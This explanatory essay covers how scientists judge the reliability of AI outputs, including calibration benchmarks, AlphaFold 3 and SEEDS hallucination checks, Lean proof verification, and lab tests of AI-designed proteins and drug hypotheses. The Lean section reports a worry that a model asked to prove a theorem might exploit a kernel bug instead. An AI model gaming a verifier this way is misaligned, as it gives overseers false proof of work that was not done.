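Combining models helps somewhat. When Tu and colleagues averaged the agents' rankings for each task, the combined ranking scored 0.081 higher than the average single ranking. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. Agents also tended to agree more on the tasks they ranked well, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. But on one cancer task, 11 model combinations agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90, and scored only 0.27. Semantic entropy similarly fails to detect an error that a single model repeats.

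### Training models to give accurate probabilities

Models' own ratings are often poor, but training might improve them. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tried this in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built a benchmark, EDB-Bio, from three large collections of results on how drugs affect gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one cancer cell line. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

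Igoe and colleagues scored these probabilities with the Brier score, which is (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 70% of hypotheses of a certain kind are true. The average score is then:

- if the model states 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- if the model states 100%: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

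Any stated probability other than 70% gives a worse average than 0.21. A scoring rule is called strictly proper when, as here, a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. Right-or-wrong grading is not strictly proper, because it does not take the model's confidence into account.

Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Before any special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than this. Yet when given one true and one false hypothesis, they rated the true one higher about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but the probabilities they gave were generally too low.

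Low probabilities might be sensible outside the benchmark, where most hypotheses of this kind may well be false. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%, their calibration improved modestly, but they became worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

Igoe and colleagues got better results by training several versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with strictly proper scoring rules. All of them beat the constant 50% forecast in each of the three fields. The best had a Brier score of 0.177 and rated the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time. Versions rewarded directly for their Brier scores were better calibrated but somewhat worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

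Part of the improvement was limited to the fields used in training. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the model on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

Igoe and colleagues also used their trained models to choose which experiment's result to reveal next. For each candidate, the method estimated how much the result would reduce the model's uncertainty about the hypothesis. The first experiment it chose reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when a model picked an experiment directly. This comparison favours the method, because they measured uncertainty with one of their own trained models. The method's lead over Opus 5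 was small when measured by the final probability assigned to the correct conclusion.

Training on past outcomes has also helped with predictions about AI research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gave models descriptions of two machine-learning methods and had them predict which would score higher on a benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% after training on about 10,000 such pairs.

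### Why the results differ

The four main benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Measure of confidence | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Choice between two abstracts | Difference in perplexity | Accuracy rose with confidence |
| *SciPredict* | Written, numerical or multiple-choice | Stated rating from 1 to 5 | Almost none |
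| *Science Prediction Universe* | Ranking | Expected score, stated in 63 runs | Almost none |
| EDB-Bio, before training | Probability for a given hypothesis | The same probability | Fair ranking, poor calibration |

Choosing between two options is much easier than producing an answer. Suppose a model picks the true result over any single false one 81% of the time, and now has to pick it out from nine false ones. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would succeed only about 15% of the time (0.81⁹). They aren't independent, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 81%. Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of providing options directly, by removing them from their multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the same experiments fell for essentially every family of models.

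How confidence is measured may also matter. Luo and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities and warned that answers in words may be less reliable. Sehwag and colleagues used stated ratings because companies often don't reveal those probabilities, and because the probabilities of single tokens don't combine well into a measure of confidence in a whole claim. No one has used both measures on the same *SciPredict* questions, so we can't tell from the two benchmarks how much of the difference comes from this choice.

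Stated confidence is sometimes useful. In EDB-Bio, models ranked hypotheses better than chance using probabilities they stated in words. The task may have been easier because the models were given relevant evidence and judged hypotheses that someone else had written. In *Science Prediction Universe*, the agents judged their own work. In the 63 reports that gave an expected score, the median expectation was 0.61, the median result was 0.49, and the correlation between the two was only 0.13. Tu and colleagues suggest that the agents checked whether their calculations were stable but not whether they had calculated the right quantity.

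Leaving easy questions out of a test lowers average accuracy and can hide a real link between confidence and accuracy, because fewer questions remain on which a model should be very sure. Such selection can't fully explain the *SciPredict* result, since the experts' ratings separated predictable questions from unpredictable ones in the same set.

Some subjects may be more predictable than others. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, many of which appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of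 human forecasters. Models learn from a vast amount of text in which people express opinions, which is roughly what survey experiments measure, but far less text describes how a new copper–gold electrode behaves.

### Picking out valid predictions in advance

BrainBench and EDB-Bio both contain as many true options as false ones, which makes a moderately accurate model look more useful than it would be in a search for something new. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true hypotheses and rejects 80% of false ones. If half of the hypotheses are true, 80% of those it accepts are true. If one in 100 is true, only about 4% of those it accepts are true. Testing only the accepted hypotheses would still raise the chance of success from 1% to about 4%, which could save many experiments, but the model's acceptance is not enough reason to believe a hypothesis.

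Past accuracy helps to identify reliable predictions when the new question is close to the old ones. A chemist who had seen the models rank the conductivity of lithium solutions almost perfectly would have good reason to trust their next conductivity ranking, but trusting them on the voltage range would have badly misled her. In EDB-Bio, too, much of the ability to tell true from false didn't carry over to a new field.

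The predictions easiest to recognise as valid may also add the least to what scientists already expect. Luo and colleagues point out that a result a model predicted with high confidence might be an incremental advance, while a result that contradicts the model could reveal a gap or an error in the literature. They worry that scientists will avoid studies whose expected results conflict with a model's prediction.

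Either of the usual tests of reliability, agreement between models or stated confidence, would probably have rejected one of the best predictions in *Science Prediction Universe*. The task was to rank a strain sensor's response at four temperatures. Ten of the 13 model combinations assumed a steady trend with temperature, and each scored either 0.222 or −0.222. Opus 5.5 modelled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.978. Luck may have played a part, because three of the temperatures were nearly tied in its report and its stated confidence was low.

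## Screening outputs with established knowledge of the subject

Scientists can also compare a model's output with what they already know about its subject. Unlike the model's stated confidence or its agreement with other models, this knowledge doesn't come from the models. Two atoms can't occupy the same space, for example, so a predicted molecule with overlapping atoms must be wrong somewhere, even if the model's stated confidence is high.

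Rathkopf argues that established knowledge of the subject lets scientists draw reliable conclusions from models that hallucinate. He defines hallucinations as misrepresentations of the target, so knowledge of the target can help catch them. His two main examples are AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, and SEEDS, which generates weather forecasts.

### The reliability of a workflow

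The argument draws on reliabilism, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Under this theory, the believer doesn't have to be able to show that the process is reliable.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this theory to computer programs whose inner workings nobody understands. In their view, scientists can trust such a program if they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as benchmark results. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous science also requires knowing how and why a method fails, and scientists generally can't trace a neural network's error to a particular step in its computation.

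Rathkopf argues that scientists only need to know roughly when errors occur, and enough about the phenomenon being modelled to catch them. They can then build a workflow that combines the model with a set of checks. Some checks discard suspect parts of the output, and others change how people read it, for example by adding a warning.

Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs are hallucinations, and a filter discards 90% of them along with 5% of the good outputs. Of the 780 remaining outputs, 20 (about 2.6%) are hallucinations. The model still hallucinates 20% of the time, but someone who uses only the outputs that pass the filter will rarely be misled.

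### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, built by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins and of the complexes they form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, which calculated a single best estimate, it generates atom positions with a diffusion model. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) warn that such a model "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions". These regions, which biologists call intrinsically disordered, occur in many proteins and have no stable shape, so a compact fold misrepresents them. The invented folds can be hard to spot because a diffusion model produces sharp local detail even where it is uncertain about atom positions.

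To reduce the problem, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from another model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer typically represents disordered regions as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. The loops aren't accurate either, since a disordered region has no single shape, but biologists can recognise them as a sign of disorder. This method, called cross-distillation, greatly reduced the invented folds but didn't eliminate them.

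As the next safeguard, AlphaFold 3 ranks its candidate structures, typically 25, by predicted accuracy. The developers also used their knowledge of chemistry to adjust the ranking. It penalises overlapping atoms, and it favours structures with more surface exposed to the surrounding water because disordered regions tend to be extended rather than compact.

Ranking candidates cannot yield a sound result if all of them are flawed. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins bound to small molecules, Abramson and colleagues divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule overlapped the protein or if part of it was the mirror image of the correct form. Even so, 4.4% of the selected candidates had a mirror-image error. A candidate with such a large penalty should rank first only if nearly all the others are flawed too, so the model had probably produced no sound candidate in these cases.

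Finally, AlphaFold 3 gives each part of the winning structure a confidence score. The score estimates a measure called the local distance difference test, or LDDT, which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains how it works. For every pair of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), one checks how closely the prediction reproduces the distance between them. Then

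LDDT = 100 × (f₀.₅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₄) / 4

where f₀.₅ is the share of distances that are right to within 0.5 ångströms, f₁ the share right to within 1 ångström, and so on. If the four shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%, the score is 82. For a new protein there is no experimental structure to compare with, so a separate part of the network, trained to predict errors, estimates the score. Biologists call the estimate pLDDT. They usually treat values above 70 as confident, and values below 50 often indicate disorder.

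### Errors that get past the checks

A test on artificial proteins supports the idea that a workflow can improve while its model keeps making errors. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) created 78 sequences, each a short random sequence repeated ten times. AlphaFold 3 folded 44 of them into β-solenoids, a kind of coil, while AlphaFold 2 folded 32. But AlphaFold 3's average confidence score (pLDDT) was 60.9, compared with 76.7 for AlphaFold 2, and only two of its β-solenoids scored above 80, compared with 16. Its lower scores gave users much better warning that the structures were doubtful.

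Some of the coils that AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence seem to extend a pattern from its training data too far. These coils had negatively charged amino acids stacked inside the protein, where the charges would repel one another. Calcium ions hold such stacks together in certain natural β-solenoids, but the predicted structures that Pratt and colleagues examined had no suitable place for calcium. The researchers suggest that the natural proteins in the training data may have led the model to predict the stacks.

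In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with experimental records for 72 real proteins, each more than 75% disordered. They counted an amino acid as predicted to be ordered if its confidence score (pLDDT) was above 70. They classed 22% of amino acids as hallucinations and 10% as disordered parts that are known to fold under some conditions. The predictions matched the records for the other 68%. Among amino acids with a known role in biological processes, the hallucination rate was 18%. Changing the random seed hardly altered the confidence scores, so repeating the prediction wouldn't have exposed these errors.

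The 22% is better read as the rate at which AlphaFold 3's confidence score is misleading for proteins of this difficult kind than as the rate at which the model invents structure. It includes false alarms, where amino acids that do have a stable structure received a low score. It also leaves out any invented fold with a low score, because the study used the score, not the predicted shape, to judge order.

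A larger comparison suggests that exposure to water, a known feature of disordered regions, is a better guide to disorder than the model's confidence. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025) tested many ways of finding disorder in 319 proteins. A method based only on how exposed each part of AlphaFold 3's structure was to water came fifth. Given one disordered and one ordered amino acid, it ranked them correctly 94.7% of the time. AlphaFold 3's confidence score, pLDDT, came 13th, two places behind AlphaFold 2's, apparently because the newer model is often more confident in regions where the older one was unsure. The test left out amino acids whose status was uncertain, so these methods probably do less well in ordinary use.

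Checks based on chemistry can also test the wrong property. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for about 23,400 human proteins using a new score based on how tightly amino acids pack. In 15.8% of the structures, at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a packing score that indicated an implausible structure. Most of these were in long, bent helices. Standard checks of the angles between atoms flagged few of them, since a helix can have normal angles at every turn and still be implausible as a whole. However, Sarti and Cazals trained their score on imperfect labels and couldn't measure its accuracy, so the 15.8% is a rate of disagreement between two scores, not of confirmed errors.

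A physically possible structure can also pass every check of this kind and still be wrong for the given conditions. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, and all ten samples that Abramson and colleagues show for the protein on its own are closed.

### SEEDS

Small errors in measurements of today's weather grow quickly in a forecast. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, and estimate the chance of rain from the share of members in which it rains. Each member takes a lot of computing, so the main US ensemble has only 31. Li, Carver and colleagues (2024), in *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, trained SEEDS, a model that generates 512 new members from two of these in less than three minutes. Each new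 member is a global map of eight quantities, including temperature, pressure and wind.

A member shows one way the weather might turn out, so it isn't a hallucination just because the day turns out differently. Rathkopf counts it as one if it shows weather that physics rules out. His example is the relation between temperature and pressure. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure. The thickness of a layer between pressures p₁ and p₂ is approximately

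thickness = (R T / g) × ln(p₁/p₂)

where T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant for air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, which is roughly the lower half of the atmosphere, each extra degree adds about 20 metres. A generated map could contain a believable temperature and a believable thickness that contradict each other. SEEDS produces temperatures at only two levels, so a check could detect only large contradictions of this kind.

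Li and colleagues found that the maps resembled real weather in their spatial patterns and in how the quantities varied together, but acknowledged that individual ensemble members may still contain hallucinations. Rathkopf argues that these do little harm if they are not too common or too correlated. One bad member in an ensemble of 512 can change an estimated probability by at most 0.2 percentage points.

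It is easy to calculate what happens when they are common. Suppose that a share h of the members are hallucinations, and that the event occurs in a share r of those and a share p of the sound members. The ensemble then gives a probability of

(1 − h)p + hr

which is off by h(r − p). If h is 1%, the error is at most 1 percentage point. If h is 20%, p is 5% and r is 60%, the ensemble gives 16% instead of 5%. Generating more members doesn't help, because the error doesn't depend on their number.

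Dilution also works badly for rare events, the main reason for wanting a large ensemble. An event with a 1% chance should appear in about five of 512 members, so the estimate would double if five hallucinated members also showed it.

Correlated errors cause a similar problem. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of c, averaging N members reduces the error only as much as averaging

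N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent members would. With 512 members and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Some correlation is likely, because every member comes from the same network and the same two starting forecasts. Physics-based ensembles have shared errors too. The US ensemble tends to be too cold near the ground, and a week before the extreme heat in Lisbon on 14 July 2022, none of its 31 members was as hot there as the day turned out to be. SEEDS did generate members that hot, although neither of the two forecasts it started from was.

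The strongest reason to trust SEEDS is therefore its record rather than the size of its ensembles. Li and colleagues trained it on forecasts for 2000 to 2019 and tested it on the weather of 2022. It was slightly less accurate overall than the full US ensemble but slightly better at predicting extreme values. A second version, trained partly on a reconstruction of past weather to correct the US ensemble's biases, was noticeably better at predicting temperatures near the ground. Hallucinations that badly distorted the probabilities should have lowered these scores. Other diffusion models have done well in similar tests. According to *Understanding machine learning weather prediction by designing a cost-efficient model*, Google DeepMind's GenCast was more accurate than a leading European ensemble on over 96% of the measures tested.

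But the accuracy scores for SEEDS measured each quantity at each place separately, so they provide little evidence about whether the values on a map fit together. This matters for uses such as planning a ship's route, which depend on the weather in many places at once. One year of weather also contains few examples of the rarest events. As Rathkopf points out, success on past weather is evidence about future forecasts only if the conditions are similar in the ways that affect accuracy, and meteorologists need to know their subject to judge whether they are.

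### Whether later tests make screening unnecessary

One could object that screening matters little because scientists will test the important predictions anyway. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished how scientists arrive at a hypothesis (the context of discovery) from how they test it (the context of justification), and held that only the tests bear on whether to accept it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks and argues that nobody needs to understand a network that only supplied the hypothesis.

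In one of his examples, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a mathematical knot from its geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that the two kinds of property were connected. The mathematicians worked out which geometric properties mattered most, proposed a formula, revised it when they found exceptions, and proved the result. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be valid even if the network had been unreliable.

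Rathkopf uses AlphaFold to support his reply that scientists need grounds for trusting an output before they pursue it. He says its developers won funding partly because, even before large-scale tests, they had theoretical reasons to expect accurate structures. This is true but doesn't refute Duede, who agrees that scientists need reasons to pursue one idea over another and that the process of discovery should be as reliable as possible. Duede thinks a good track record is enough for that purpose. He also accepts that AI has uses beyond discovery. In a footnote, he gives protein folding as a case in which scientists treat the output as a finding, which does need justification.

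A better argument for Rathkopf's position is that people use many outputs without testing them. The public AlphaFold database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, and determining one by experiment can take months or years. Most of them will probably never be tested, but biologists still use them. Weather forecasts are tested when the storm arrives, but a city has to decide whether to evacuate before then. In such cases, the main reason to believe an output is the workflow that produced it. Duede's account fits cases like the knots, where a proof can show that a suggestion is right and a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

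Rathkopf's workflows depend on track records too. The AlphaFold 3 and SEEDS papers compared predictions with experimental structures and past weather to show that their checks worked. Knowledge of the subject adds a way to judge whether a new case resembles the ones in the record. For instance, AlphaFold 2 had an excellent record on natural proteins, but a biologist would have good reason to doubt that it would do as well on random sequences repeated ten times.

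### When established knowledge is incomplete or wrong

Rathkopf accepts that these workflows require mature knowledge of the target. Biochemists know a great deal about how atoms pack together, and meteorologists have physical equations and daily observations. A young field may have too little knowledge to build a filter, even though new predictions might be especially valuable there.

Established knowledge can also be incomplete in ways that make a correct prediction look false. *DisProt in 2024* describes proteins that are disordered in experiments but for which AlphaFold 2 predicts a fold with high confidence. Many of them fold when they bind to something, as the bacterial protein YefM does when it binds to another protein. The predicted fold is wrong for YefM on its own but may be right for the bound form, and a filter that rejected every predicted fold in a region listed as disordered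 would discard it. Some of the listings may also be wrong. *The Origin of Discrepancies between Predictions and Annotations in Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* gives part of the human protein CD166 as a possible example.

The discovery of quasicrystals shows how a well-supported principle can count against a true result. In 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons at an alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers thought this was impossible. They defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and no repeating arrangement can have that symmetry, just as regular pentagons can't tile a floor without gaps. Shechtman's results weren't published until 1984, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, rejected them for the rest of his life. The mathematics was correct, but the definition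 was too narrow, because atoms can form an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Crystallographers later changed the definition, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

If a model had proposed a quasicrystal in 1981, a filter based on the crystallography of the time would have rejected it. That filter would still have been right in most cases. Ordinary crystals that have grown together at an angle can produce similar diffraction patterns, which is how Pauling explained Shechtman's. The case shows that a filter with a low error rate can still reject the most important result, but it isn't an argument against filtering in general.

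Duede describes a neural network, trained on past earthquakes, that predicted where aftershocks would occur better than the best existing theory did. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the theory rated the place with the aftershock as more likely 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The network did so 85% of the time. Within a certain distance of the main earthquake, its forecasts were largely unrelated to the theory's, so a filter that kept only the forecasts that agreed with the theory would have discarded many of the better ones. The researchers instead compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. They found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts but that geophysicists hadn't thought relevant.

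The theory's poor record should have been a warning against using it as a filter. Conservation of energy has survived far more tests, and a prediction that violates it is almost certainly wrong. Scientists can reasonably discard outputs that conflict with the best-tested principles, and keep but label those that conflict only with a less well-tested theory or an incomplete database. AlphaFold 3 similarly gives a doubtful fold a low confidence score but leaves it in the structure, where a biologist with other evidence for it can still find it. However, someone has to examine the labelled outputs, which may be impractical when a model produces millions.

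## Testing novel claims by proof, experiment and literature search

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an output, even one millions of lines long. Mathematicians mostly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI models have recently made this practical for mathematicians who want to check their own papers.

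### How a proof checker works

In Lean, a proof is an object that the computer can inspect. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks every proof by calculating what each piece proves and comparing the final result with the stated theorem. The kernel accepts a piece only if it follows from Lean's axioms, a definition, or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted. Most proofs build on Mathlib, a large library of such theorems.

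Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, it matters that a proof exists, but hardly matters what the proof contains. A model can therefore hallucinate any number of times while searching for a proof, because a step that doesn't follow makes the check fail. If the model can't find a proof, though, the conjecture may still be true, and Lean can establish that it is false only by checking a proof of its negation.

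The kernel is software, and a bug could make it accept a false proof. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, people found very few serious bugs for many years, but the number found rose briefly in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked to prove a theorem might look for a bug instead. Breitner hasn't yet seen a model try this unless someone told it to.

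Lean's developers already recommended rechecking proofs with several separately written kernels. The remedy was to add con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes two remaining gaps. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Another new kernel, con-ron, uses the same method but is written in a different programming language, because the two compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

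### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A checked proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the one its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. Lean still accepts it as properly written.

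The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be true and very easy to prove, but worthless.

An expert can spot such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state it. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of a huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

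A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean might believe that a computer had checked the whole paper.

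### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

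No one could have read the code in a day, but the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks, which follow four questions from Buzzard's post:

1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
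3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche, con-ron and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

The answer to the first question is especially strong because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit their argument.

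The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on the University of Waterloo's computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check on axioms matters because anyone can prove anything in Lean by adding a convenient assumption as an axiom. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it the next day, after a five-hour run.

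These checks settle whether the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. With help from AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, which are proved in the Lean code but not yet in the guide.

Mathematicians can judge an ordinary proof only by reading it. On the day Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. Lean, by contrast, would have rejected Alpöge's code if any step had been invalid.

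### Measuring what a model has designed

Nobody can prove from axioms that a newly designed protein will bind to its target, so someone has to make the protein and measure whether it binds. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 could bind to all five targets tested.

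The company Onava made and tested 322 of these small proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. It also notes that specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which designs to test. The 10.9% is therefore the hit rate of the whole workflow, and GPT-6.2's own rate without that selection could be lower.

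Hit rates also depend on the targets. The Japanese site oaoage reports 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes for the five targets (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026), so more than half came from a single target. A different choice of five proteins could easily have doubled or halved the overall rate, so the comparison with RFdiffusion is weak.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, cites the testing company's figures, in which 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. The companies behind Claude and GPT-6.2 tested different abilities. As Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, Claude ran existing specialised design models, while GPT-6.2 worked out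 the shapes itself with reasoning and general-purpose code.

OpenAI's second experiment had much higher hit rates. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 128 bound (70%), and 179 of 272 altered fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound (66%). These designs started from proteins that already worked, and changing a working protein without breaking it is easier than designing one from nothing.

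Measurements can also be wrong. If the test detects every protein that binds but also gives a positive result for 1% of those that don't, about three of the 35 successes would be false. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 15 would be false. Only one protein succeeded on the last target, so the claim of success on all five targets would be wrong if that result were a false positive. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the measurement and by testing the protein against an unrelated target, since some proteins stick to almost anything. Even a protein that really binds may be unstable or unsafe, or have no useful effect.

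### A drug hypothesis and its control

Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several agents based on the language model Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 top suggestions and picked five for laboratory testing. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

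The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the suggestions to test, and one, KIRA6, worked. A drug that poisons every kind of cell would also kill leukaemia cells, so Gottweis and colleagues also tested KIRA6 on blood cells without leukaemia. The table gives the concentration that halved growth in each type of cell, so lower figures mean a stronger effect.

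| Cells | Leukaemia | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Yes | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Yes | 144 |
| TK6 (control) | No | 180 |
| HL-60 | Yes | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Yes | 1,750 |

KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a leukaemia cells as against the control cells, a promising result. But it was hardly more potent against NOMO-1 cells than against the control, and it would harm the control cells at doses too low to do much to the other two types of leukaemia cell. The comparison therefore supports the hypothesis for only one of the four types, though the hypothesis would have looked right for all four without the control.

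Three successes in five are too few to give a good estimate of Co-Scientist's general hit rate, because they are statistically compatible with any true rate from about 15% to 95%. One success in three is compatible with almost any rate. The experts who chose the drugs also deserve part of the credit. Comparing Co-Scientist's drugs with others that the same experts chose without it would better measure what it adds. In another test, it suggested three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs against two of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue. Gottweis and colleagues say that testing hypotheses on a large scale isn't feasible, because each experiment takes so much time and money.

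A drug that works in cells may also fail to help patients. Binimetinib, one of the first three successful drugs, worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cells. But it had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with leukaemia patients whose earlier treatments had failed. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and only another trial could show whether that works.

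### False positives and second checks

The reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the claims tested that are true. If 20 of 1,000 claims are true, a check that passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones will pass 18 true claims and 49 false ones. As a result, only 27% of the claims that pass are true.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of true candidates divided by the number of false ones:

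odds after the check = odds before × (share of true candidates that pass / share of false candidates that pass)

The odds that a candidate is true start at 20/980, and passing the check multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Passing a second check with the same error rates multiplies them by 18 again, if its errors are independent of the first check's. About 16 true candidates and 2.5 false ones pass both checks, so 87% of those that pass are true. The two checks together discard about four of the 20 true candidates.

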